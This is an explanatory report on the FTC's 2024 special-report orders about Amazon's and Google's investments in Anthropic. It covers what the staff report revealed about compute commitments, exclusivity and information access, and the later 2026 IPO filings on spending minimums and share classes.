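# The FTC's 2024 order to Anthropic on its Google and Amazon deals

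## What the FTC asked Anthropic and what it published

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces federal competition and consumer protection law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google had each invested in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

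The three investors are cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, and AI developers need enormous amounts of computing to train and run their models. The money a cloud provider invested in a developer could therefore return to it as payment for computing. The FTC wanted to know what else the investors had obtained, such as a say in the developer's decisions, exclusive rights, or access to information about its finances and technology. Its staff published a redacted report in January 2025 that mostly left out which company had agreed to which terms. Anthropic disclosed some of the later terms in its stock market filings in autumn 2026.

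### What a 6(b) order is

The order takes its name from section 6(b) of the 1914 FTC Act. That section lets the Commission require a company to give "answers in writing to specific questions" about its business, conduct, management and relations with other companies. The Commission can require those answers under oath.

A company that receives the order must answer it. According to an FTC memo on the agency's powers (FTC, 2025), the company can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the order, and the Commission can ask a court to enforce it. A company that still refuses after a notice of default has a thirty-day grace period, then owes a penalty for each further day.

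When the FTC investigates a possible antitrust violation, its lawyers usually send subpoenas or civil investigative demands, which are similar but can also require written answers. The Commission can bring a case only if it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law or has broken it. A 6(b) study requires no such suspicion, so the order to Anthropic did not imply that the FTC thought it had done anything wrong. The study could still bear on enforcement, however, since the FTC noted when it announced the orders that findings from such studies can inform its later actions.

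The FTC later used the same power to send its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) to companies offering AI companion products, again with a 45-day deadline.

Confidentiality rules explain most of what is frustrating about the published report. Section 6(f) of the FTC Act lets the Commission publish what it learns when doing so serves the public interest, but does not authorize it to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial and financial information. Under Section 21, if a company marks a document confidential and the Commission disagrees, the Commission must give the company at least ten days' notice before releasing it. The company can use that time to ask a federal court to stop the release. The Commission may publish the results of a study as long as it does not reveal protected information. In the cover letter to the five companies, the FTC (2024) promised to report such information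 only in aggregate or anonymously.

These rules restrict public access far more than government access. The Commission can share confidential material with other law enforcement agencies that agree to protect it, and the confidentiality provisions do not stop it from giving the material to Congress.

### The two deals as they stood in January 2024

Google invested first. *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger that will take on* (Mollman, 2023) cited a Financial Times report that Google was paying $300 million for roughly 10% of Anthropic. By October, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023), Google had invested $550 million earlier that year, added another $500 million, and committed $1.5 billion more. An Anthropic spokesperson gave the last two figures in Reuters' *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival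 Anthropic* (2023). Google had also signed a separate multi-year cloud contract with Anthropic.

In September 2023, Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion and take a minority stake. Bloomberg reported that Amazon had invested $1.25 billion and had an option to invest another $2.75 billion, which would expire in the first quarter of 2024, within weeks of the FTC's orders.

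Amazon's investment and Google's October investment were both made through convertible notes, a kind of loan that turns into shares at the company's next funding round. Their eventual stakes in Anthropic therefore depended partly on a valuation that had not yet been set.

The public knew more about what Amazon was getting in return than about what Google was getting. Amazon announced that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would become Anthropic's "primary cloud provider" and that Anthropic planned to run most of its workloads there. Anthropic would train future models on Amazon's own chips, Trainium and Inferentia. It would also offer those models through Bedrock, the Amazon service where customers can use models from several developers, and give AWS customers early access to some features for customizing them. Anthropic stressed that its governance had not changed and that it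 would still be guided by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and have the authority to elect a majority of its directors.

Before the Amazon deal, Anthropic had run mainly on its own servers and on computing rented from Google, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, and the closeness of the deal surprised some people at Google. Amazon and Google, rivals in cloud computing, now both had a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither Amazon's announcement nor Anthropic's specified what "primary" obliged Anthropic to do, or what would happen if it ran most of its work elsewhere. FTC staff later cited such gaps in the public record as their reason for the study.

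### What the order asked for

The Commission voted 3-0 to issue the orders. The cover letter is dated 24 January 2024, and the FTC announced the study the next day, naming Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI as the recipients. Each had 45 days from receipt to respond, but the FTC was still receiving material through September 2024.

The text of the questions is in an appendix to the staff report, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). It is a template for all five companies, with a blank marked "PARTNER COMPANY". Anthropic's answers are not public. In condensed form, each company had to provide:

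1. All agreements for the investment or partnership, down to term sheets and side letters, with an explanation of every strategic rationale that the company or its officers, directors or employees had discussed.
2. Documents sufficient to show "the nature and extent" of its interaction with the partner and its influence over it. The order lists the decisions that count: launching, developing and discontinuing products, setting prices, granting access, hiring and allocating staff. It also covers the subjects, dates and participants of regular meetings, and any governance or oversight rights, with board seats as the example.
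3. All analyses, reports, studies and surveys, by or for senior management, of the deal's effect on competition, on other companies, and on the company's own market position and investment plans.
4. Senior management's documents since 1 January 2022 on exclusivity between the partners, on privileged access to each other's products, and on restrictions on the partner's freedom to set prices and terms or to decide who gets access. The same item covers competitive conditions in cloud computing and generative AI, and the company's willingness to supply others.
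5. Everything it had already given to any other government body, foreign ones included, in an inquiry into the same matters.

The item on exclusivity covers any "agreement or expectation", so an understanding that was never put in a contract would count if senior managers had written about it. Readers of the FTC's press release could easily have missed this item, since the summary describes it as a question about competition for AI inputs and resources and doesn't use the word "exclusivity".

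Parts of the template fit a cloud provider much better than a developer. In the copy with Amazon's name in the blank, Anthropic had to describe its influence over Amazon and any limits on Amazon's freedom to set prices. Amazon had to answer the same questions about Anthropic, where they were central to the inquiry. The most useful evidence about influence over Anthropic may therefore have come from Amazon's and Google's files. Because investors and developers both had to produce the contracts and explain their reasons, FTC staff could also compare how the two sides of a deal understood it.

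### What the staff published

The FTC's Office of Technology released its report on 17 January 2025. All five commissioners voted to let staff issue it, although two dissented in part. The report uses information the companies had supplied by September 2024 and public information up to January 2025. By then, Amazon's publicly reported investment in Anthropic had reached $8 billion and Google's $2.55 billion, while Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had reached $13.75 billion. Half of Amazon's total came from a new investment that it announced in November 2024, after the companies had stopped sending documents, so the report contains little about the terms of that round.

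FTC staff wrote that their report is not a formal legal or economic analysis, that it does not assess whether anyone broke the law, and that its views are not necessarily the Commission's. To judge the effect on competition, they would have needed facts from companies outside the study, such as rival cloud providers and other AI developers. The chapter on consequences is accordingly titled "Areas to Watch", and nearly every claim in it contains a "could" or a "might". For example, staff reasoned from contract terms and technical facts that the partnerships could make it harder for a developer to change cloud providers, but they did not measure an effect.

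Black bars in the report cover company names, figures and, in places, whole sentences. Many footnotes citing internal documents read only "Respondent Document Submission" followed by another bar. In one passage, which the FTC also used in a blog post about the report, someone at a cloud provider complained that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of scarce AI chips and getting steep discounts. The bars hide the size of the discounts and what they applied to, and FTC staff did not name the provider. Anthropic may or may not have been one of those customers.

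### How to read a finding with no name on it

Some of the anonymous findings can still be tied to Anthropic, because the study covered only three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Any two of them include at least one of Anthropic's. So when staff wrote that "multiple partnerships" contain a certain term, that term must be in Anthropic's deal with Amazon, its deal with Google, or both. The same can't be concluded from a finding about "at least one partnership", because that one could be Microsoft's.

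The same reasoning applies to the investors, which the report calls CSPs (cloud service providers), because any two of the three must include Amazon or Google. It doesn't apply to "respondents", the word for all five companies that received orders, because two respondents could be Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Wording in the staff report | Could it be true without Anthropic's deals? | What follows for Anthropic |
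|---|---|---|
| "At least one partnership" | Yes, if it is Microsoft and OpenAI's | Nothing certain |
| "Multiple partnerships" | No | True of the Amazon deal, the Google deal or both |
| "At least one CSP" | Yes, if it is Microsoft | Nothing certain |
| "Multiple CSPs" | No | True of Amazon, Google or both |
| "Multiple respondents" | Yes, if they are Microsoft and OpenAI | Nothing certain |

FTC staff found, for example, that multiple partnerships restrict how the developer can deal with other cloud providers or companies, so at least one of Anthropic's two deals had such a restriction. They also found that at least one partnership lets the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, which might describe only Microsoft and OpenAI. They wrote that multiple respondents may regard the investments as linked to the cloud spending, which might not refer to Anthropic, Amazon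 or Google.

According to a footnote in the report's summary, a given term may not apply to all three partnerships. Several headings nonetheless begin "The partnerships provide" or "The partnerships include", as if all three shared the term.

The three deals differed too much to assume that each was equally likely to contain a given term, so the odds that an "at least one" finding concerns Anthropic can't be put at two in three just because two of the deals are its own. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI dated from 2019 and involved the most money, and OpenAI had publicly called Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. For a finding about strong control or exclusivity, Microsoft's deal is at least as reasonable a guess as Anthropic's.

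Readers can sometimes identify an unnamed company from public information. For example, staff wrote that under one partnership the cloud provider is to be described as the developer's primary cloud provider, and they cited Amazon's September 2023 press release about Anthropic in a footnote. They also mentioned a cloud provider that had reportedly put its partner's model into a home voice assistant, and cited a news story about Amazon's Alexa and Claude. Both facts were public before the report came out, which is why staff could cite sources that identify the companies.

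## Compute commitments and exclusivity

A compute commitment is a developer's promise to spend at least a set amount on one cloud provider's computing services. The developer can use these services to train models, run them for customers or store data. All three partnerships in the study included a compute commitment.

### Circular spending

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for investment money that returns to the investor as payment for its cloud services. Staff wrote that developers had to spend "a large portion" of the investment with the investor. According to public figures, Amazon first invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, an average of $800 million a year. Google invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. On these figures, Anthropic had to spend as much with Amazon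 as Amazon first invested, and at least $450 million more with Google than Google invested.

Amazon's net cost for its stake was the cost of providing the computing. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar's worth of cloud services costs Amazon 60 cents to supply. Amazon then pays out $4 billion, gets $4 billion back, and spends $2.4 billion supplying Anthropic, so its $4 billion stake costs it $2.4 billion. On the same assumption, Google's $2.55 billion stake costs it $1.35 billion. Staff made this point without numbers, writing that the provider is "effectively investing in the partnership through the provision of cloud computing". They thought providers may have wanted to limit their potential losses.

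The illustration leaves out how much computing Anthropic would have bought anyway. Anthropic was already renting computing from Google before Google's largest investment, and any rental that would have continued without Google's money was not a new sale.

It also leaves out discounts, which raise the provider's real cost per dollar of revenue. Some providers gave their partners discounts significantly larger than certain advertised ones. Even advertised discounts could be large, and Google publicly offered around 56% off some AI computing for a three-year commitment. But staff did not study what other big customers negotiated privately, so the report doesn't show whether the partners got a better deal than any customer of their size would have.

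Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, bringing its total to $8 billion. FTC staff listed Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon as at least $4 billion, but that figure excludes anything Anthropic promised in the November round. Comparing it with the full $8 billion could therefore understate how much of Amazon's investment Anthropic had committed to spend with Amazon.

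At least one provider claimed publicly that its investment and the cloud commitment were separate and that different teams had handled them. The internal documents suggest a closer connection, as one provider listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. Both could be true, since separate teams can negotiate two contracts that senior management sees as a package.

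According to another document, a provider thought its potential losses from such a deal were limited because it could resell the computing capacity it had built, or use it itself, if the developer ran out of money. This was reasonable while AI chips were scarce. The reasoning is weaker for a general slump in demand, when a developer would also be most likely to default.

### Exclusivity, preference and parity

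Exclusivity binds a developer to one cloud provider for some product, service or use. The only exclusive deal the companies had publicly named was Microsoft's with OpenAI. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI reaffirmed that Microsoft's cloud would run all of OpenAI's work. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI.

Anthropic was buying computing from both Amazon and Google, so neither can have been its exclusive supplier of computing. Either could still have had exclusive rights to something narrower, such as one product or feature.

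A preference is weaker than exclusivity because the developer can still work with other providers but gives one of them something better or earlier. One public example is the early access AWS customers got to some of Claude's customization features.

The meaning of "primary" status is less clear. In November 2024 Amazon, already Anthropic's "primary cloud provider", also became its "primary training partner". FTC staff discussed the "primary cloud provider" label under brand association, as a term about how the companies describe their relationship.

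A parity term requires the developer to treat a provider as well as it treats some other sales channel. One provider said it had sought parity in the timing of model releases and updates (its "core ask"), as well as in features, prices, marketing, and what the developer's salespeople earned for a sale, though it did not necessarily get all of these.

Staff found that a term in at least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud platform on a par with those on its own API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. The developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better model for its own API to persuade customers to buy direct.

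This term may not come from Amazon's deal with Anthropic, even though Claude's availability on Bedrock was a very public part of that deal. Staff wrote that "at least one" deal had the term, so it could belong to Microsoft and OpenAI alone. Anthropic's use of two clouds doesn't settle the matter, because although a developer can't give two providers exclusive rights to the same thing, it can give both of them parity by releasing each model on both clouds on the same day.

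FTC staff described the restrictions in "multiple partnerships", which must include at least one of Anthropic's, in two ways. In the chapter on contract terms, they wrote that the provisions limit a developer's ability to "share accrued benefits" with other cloud providers or companies. In the later chapter on possible consequences, they wrote that the same provisions limit its ability to "operate with" those companies, which sounds far more serious. The later passage refers back to the earlier one, and its only example is Microsoft's exclusivity with OpenAI, so the narrower, earlier wording is safer to apply to Anthropic. That wording might cover a ban on passing on improvements the partners had made together, but staff did not publish the clauses.

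### What it costs to leave

Switching costs are the money, time and engineering that a developer needs to move to another cloud provider or chip. Some come from contracts. A developer that has committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon still owes the money even if Google makes a better offer, and it may have to stay with its provider to receive further investment. FTC staff also suspected that developers accept longer commitments when a provider offers investment and computing together. Providers may also charge "egress fees" for moving data out of their clouds, and AI developers store a great deal of data.

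Other switching costs are technical, as with Amazon's Trainium chips, which companies could rent in Amazon's cloud but not buy. The software that Anthropic uses to run its models on Trainium depends on Neuron, an AWS toolkit that works only with Amazon's AI chips. Anthropic would have to rewrite that software to use another kind of chip. To move the work to another cloud provider, it would have to rewrite the software and also pay to change clouds. Anissa Gardizy, a reporter whom staff quoted, warned in November 2024 that relying on Trainium could also make it harder for Anthropic to lease its own data centers.

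The staff report has little evidence on how long it takes to move to another cloud. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud and appears to have still been moving in December 2020, 17 months later. The only evidence for the later date is one code change, labeled "move to azure", in OpenAI's public repository for an older model.

Anthropic also helps Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, design future generations of Trainium. Through such work, developers can get chips that suit their models, and providers get advice from some of the most demanding users. At least one participant in a partnership estimated that this work had improved the performance that providers got for their money. At least one provider also wanted to make sure that a major developer was not training only on a rival's chips. Making Trainium fit Claude better lowers Anthropic's cost of staying with Amazon and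 increases what it would lose by leaving.

### Computing for other developers

The partnerships could also affect developers outside them. A provider that owns a stake in one developer has a reason to favor it when computing is scarce, and computing was very scarce when the FTC began its study. In 2023, developers reported waiting months for AI chips. That year, one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups, which needed short bursts of capacity and couldn't commit to long contracts. FTC staff did not know whether access to computing had improved since.

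If a contract discourages a large developer from using other clouds, it also indirectly leaves everyone with fewer places to rent computing power, because smaller cloud providers lose a customer that could have paid for their expansion.

Staff did not show that either had happened. The startup complaint is evidence of a shortage, and a provider might well have served its biggest customers first even if it owned no shares in them.

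The amounts have since become much larger. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts publicly known computing contracts at their maximum value and puts OpenAI's at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. The two developers account for nearly nine-tenths of the total, but many of the contracts pay for data centers that don't exist yet, so the contracts do not reduce the computing available to others dollar for dollar. OpenAI's contracts include about $300 billion with Oracle, so it is no longer tied to Microsoft's cloud as it was in 2023.

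### Anthropic's commitments in 2026

The current figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and had amended it three times by 17 November.

According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), the original filing had Anthropic spending at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage". In the amendment of 2 November, Google's minimum rose to $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The table uses the amended figures for these three companies and also includes SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary that rents computing capacity to Anthropic on quite different terms.

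| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above for Microsoft, or for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
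| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. AIStockWire described the same exit terms for the three cloud providers after the amendment of 10 November.

Amazon's minimum averages $11 billion a year, almost 14 times the yearly average under the 2023 contract. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) put Amazon's investment at $18 billion by the end of June, and Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more. Even if Anthropic spent all $33 billion with Amazon, that would cover only 30% of the total minimum. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March and offered up to $20 billion more, together about a quarter of its minimum.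 In 2023, the two companies' investments could have paid for all or most of what Anthropic had promised to spend with them, but most of the money for the current minimums has to come from customers and other investors.

The contracts, as Zinner described them, also tie the new funding to computing much more explicitly than anything the staff report made public. Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones under the two companies' commercial agreements. Google's $20 billion, which Anthropic can request until December 2030, depends partly on conditions in certain computing agreements with third parties and partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the revenue-based part if Anthropic misses its targets, which Anthropic says it has historically exceeded. The $20 billion also shrinks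 by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the public offering.

Anthropic published the financing agreements as exhibits to the S-1 but redacted the most useful numbers. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the redactions include Google's revenue targets and Amazon's units of capacity. Outsiders can see that Amazon's money depends on capacity, but not how much capacity Anthropic needs for each $5 billion.

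Money can also return to Amazon through $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic that have not converted into shares. When the loans fall due, Amazon can take cash or subtract the debt from certain payments it owes Anthropic.

### Lock-in against a spread of suppliers

The three cloud minimums come to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion in computing and infrastructure commitments that Anthropic reported on 2 November. Google's minimum is under 14% of the $895.4 billion, and Amazon's is about 12%. Google's real share is larger because Anthropic has also agreed to buy an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity on Google's AI chips (TPUs), for delivery from 2028 to 2031. Google will supply some of that capacity, and Anthropic leaves the whole estimate out of its table of obligations.

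Anthropic has many other suppliers. It leases chips from the chipmaker Broadcom and rents computing from smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to another of these companies, Akamai, which Anthropic's prospectus does not name. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers. Anthropic may be using so many suppliers more because it needs capacity than because it planned to be independent. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reported that Anthropic was surprised by demand for its products and scrambled for capacity.

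Whatever the motive, Anthropic has arranged to use Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, a very different result from what an exclusive contract would produce. It must already bear much of the cost of writing software for more than one kind of chip. If Amazon raised its prices or delivered late, Anthropic could run new work elsewhere.

Anthropic could not easily move its existing spending away from Amazon, however. If it moved enough work to Google to fall below Amazon's minimum, it would pay Google for the computing and Amazon for the shortfall. This matters little while Anthropic is growing quickly, because it can meet every minimum and still choose where the additional work goes. If growth stalls, the minimums it owes to several suppliers could use up most of its budget, and it couldn't reduce them.

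That risk is real because Anthropic's customers have made few such promises. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. By 10 November, Anthropic's total obligations had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion equals $68 billion a year, slightly less than the amount due in those twelve months.

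Anthropic can cover the gap for now. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The shares it planned to sell would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, at the price range in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The SpaceXAI contract is the main exception to the lock-in. Once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than the three cloud minimums combined (about $34 billion a year on average). Anthropic could therefore cut a great deal of spending during 2027 without changing its contracts with Google or Amazon. But SpaceXAI can cancel on the same notice as Anthropic, so this is the supply Anthropic can least count on keeping.

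Flexible computing can also be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blamed short-term capacity for Anthropic's third-quarter loss, which followed a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million.

Anthropic depends on the cloud providers for sales as well as computing. EconoTimes reported that their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Finding another chip supplier would not replace the customers who buy through those marketplaces.

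## Ownership, consultation rights and access to information

An investor can have a share of a company's profits, a vote for its directors, a right to be consulted or notified before it makes decisions, or a right to see its data. A contract can grant any of these without the others. Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic but no ordinary votes, so their rights to consultation and information matter more than they would for most large shareholders.

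### Profits and votes

By the time FTC staff wrote their report, the press had reported that Amazon and Google both held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Such shares gain value with the company but give their owner no say in who runs it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority confirmed this for Google in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), its decision on whether it could review the partnership as a merger. Google had also lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which could convert only into more non-voting shares. The published decision omits the size of Google's stake.

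Revenue sharing is a separate right from ownership. A shareholder gains when the company becomes more valuable, while a partner with a revenue share receives part of the sales even if the company is losing money. According to press reports, all three partnerships included revenue sharing that covered sales through the developer's own API, which would let a provider earn money from customers who didn't use its cloud. FTC staff confirmed from internal documents that "multiple partnerships" shared revenue. Since two of the three are Anthropic's, at least one of its partnerships did. The details are redacted, and staff did not publicly confirm that Anthropic shares revenue from its own API.

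The summary of the staff report says the partnerships "leave open the possibility" that the cloud providers could buy the developers outright. The evidence in the body of the report is weaker. At least some of the five companies recognized an acquisition as a possibility, while others were less receptive to the idea. Staff quoted one company's internal comment on the subject, but its text is redacted. The companies that considered an acquisition could have been Microsoft and OpenAI, so the passage does not show that Amazon or Google ever thought of buying Anthropic, let alone that either held a contractual option to do so.

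### Consultation and advance notice

A consultation right lets an investor comment on a decision or learn of it in advance, but not make it. FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the provider's executives consult with or advise the developer. One partnership gave the provider input on a matter that is redacted in the report, and at least one gave it advance notice of important decisions. An investor that is consulted can try to change a decision, and even one that only gets notice can use the time to prepare, for example by adjusting a competing product.

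The decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) shows that Google held one of these rights. Based on the FTC staff report alone, they could all belong to Microsoft. A side letter with Anthropic, first signed in October 2022 and most recently in August 2024, gave Google a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on "significant business issues". The CMA removed the examples of such issues from the published text, along with two other rights in the same list.

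Other investors in Anthropic, whose names the CMA also removed, had this right or similar ones. Its wording closely resembles that of the standard letters startups give venture capital funds that have no board seat. Google could use what it learned differently from a typical fund, because it sells computing to Anthropic and competes with it.

Staff cautioned that the rights varied in how much the providers had used them and in how much they could affect a developer's daily operations. Staff gave no public example of a developer changing a decision after consulting its investor.

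A seat on the board would be a stronger right, since directors approve budgets and major corporate changes. An observer can attend board meetings but not vote. The staff report gives the example of Microsoft, which had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024 and said it would continue to receive information from OpenAI after giving up the seat. One person also sat on the boards of both companies for more than three years. Google, by contrast, had no right to a seat on Anthropic's board. Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust worked at Google or ever had.

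### What the investors could find out

FTC staff published far more about access to information than about voting or consultation rights. The most valuable information concerns the models. Staff defined a developer's core technologies as its models, training methods and related source code. They found that multiple partnerships gave the provider access to some of these technologies, in certain cases with rights to test or commercialize them. At least one of Anthropic's two investors therefore had such access.

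The finding covers very different kinds of access. To sell Claude through Bedrock, Amazon has to run it on Amazon's servers, and that alone might count as access to a model with a right to commercialize it. Access to training methods would be much more serious, because a provider could use them to build its own models. In the early stages of one partnership, a provider that staff did not name listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the partners might share. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large body of text.

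The broadest rights described publicly are Microsoft's. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". The staff report describes no rights that broad for Amazon or Google.

Engineers can pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. Under at least one partnership, and possibly only Microsoft and OpenAI's, employees of one company could join teams at the other, develop products with them and spend most of their working time there. One of the five companies called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property. Another document described an interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on faster responses, better fine-tuning, model training and new model architectures. Developers also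 met regularly with their providers to fix problems that were holding up their work, and got support for which an ordinary customer might have to pay extra.

The partnerships can also give cloud providers access to developers' business data. A provider knows what customers spend on a developer's models through its own cloud because it bills them, but it would not normally know how much the developer earns from direct sales or through rival clouds. At least one provider could see how many customers used its partner's own API, and it also looked at weekly revenue trends. At least one contract explicitly required the developer to share financial and performance information. One of the companies described developers' financial information as "very sensitive".

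Providers also learned what computing their partners would need. One wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", which it expected to help it compete against other clouds. Joint work on chip design added to this knowledge, which helps providers decide where to build data centers and which chips to put in them. Sharing it can also benefit developers, who want their suppliers to build the right capacity.

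A company that trains its model on a stronger model's outputs can gain some of that model's abilities without repeating all the work behind them. FTC staff found that at least one provider had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. The provider wrote that this could speed up its development. Staff also found that another provider was interested in getting its partner's data directly.

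The passage concerns two different providers, so at least one of Anthropic's investors either planned to train its own models on Claude's outputs or wanted Anthropic's data. Staff did not say which, or whether any such training took place. At least one developer also sought, or planned to seek, training data from its provider's products.

The last channel is the provider's model marketplace, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The provider can see which models are popular with which kinds of customers, and how price and speed affect demand. At least one provider tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other companies' and used the comparison to make business decisions. Staff left open whether providers respond to a successful model by building a similar one or leaving that use to the developer that already does it well.

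A developer can be exposed in this way even if the provider hasn't invested in it. Microsoft had nearly 1,700 models in its catalog in 2024 and could collect usage data on all of them. But Anthropic's exposure is unusually large. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The marketplaces bill the customers and pass the money on to Anthropic after taking their fees.

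### When the investor sells a rival model

This matters more because the investors also make their own models. Amazon sells its Titan and Nova models alongside Claude on Bedrock, and Google sells Gemini alongside Claude on Vertex AI. In its 2026 filing, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

Some internal documents show providers planning to learn from their partners. One provider described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. One wrote that if it waited for its own models to mature, it might miss the chance to develop the necessary know-how, whereas a partnership would let it "more quickly learn the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models". Another document described the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. FTC staff attributed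 this document only to a "respondent", so it could have come from a developer or a provider in any of the three partnerships.

In other documents, however, executives at one provider agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. For that provider, at least at that time, the partnership was a substitute for building a rival model. A provider that owns part of a developer, and perhaps gets a share of its revenue, also reduces its own return if it takes the developer's customers.

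FTC staff showed that providers had the access and, in some cases, the motive to copy a partner's work, but did not report that any had done so. This is enough to take the risk seriously. The size of the risk for Anthropic depends on details that staff did not publish, such as whether its contracts barred Amazon's and Google's model-building teams from seeing what their cloud teams saw.

### Google's stake in the 2025 court filings

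Court filings soon revealed some of what the regulators had kept confidential. The US Justice Department had sued Google for monopolizing internet search, and one of its proposed remedies would have made Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic submitted filings in the case, which The New York Times obtained in March 2025, about two months after the staff report.

Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to the Times report that Gruber (2026) quotes. It could own no more than 15%, and it had no voting rights, board seats or board observer rights. Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic* dates the 15% limit to 2023. Google had invested more than $3 billion and was due to provide another $750 million in September 2025 through convertible debt, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*.

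On paper, Google had a weaker position with Anthropic's board than Microsoft once had with OpenAI's. The filings do not contradict the UK decision, because an investor can have a right to consult management without a right to attend board meetings.

Anthropic opposed the Justice Department's proposal to force Google to sell its stake in the company. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown told the court that the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties with AI startups. The statement is evidence that Anthropic thought it needed an investor that had no vote, though Brown had an obvious reason to put it strongly. The Justice Department dropped the proposal.

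Amazon's percentage took longer to become public. In June 2026, Fortune still expected Anthropic's stock market listing to reveal how much Amazon and Google had at stake (*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, 2026).

### Who has the votes since the 2026 share offering

Anthropic is now listed, so the share structure in its filings is in force. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The public offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic also held a private sale to suppliers and other investors alongside the offering. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Google went ahead with its purchase of about $10 billion in shares, which leaves a further $10 billion in financing that Anthropic can request from it.

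Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate money from votes almost completely.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
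| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

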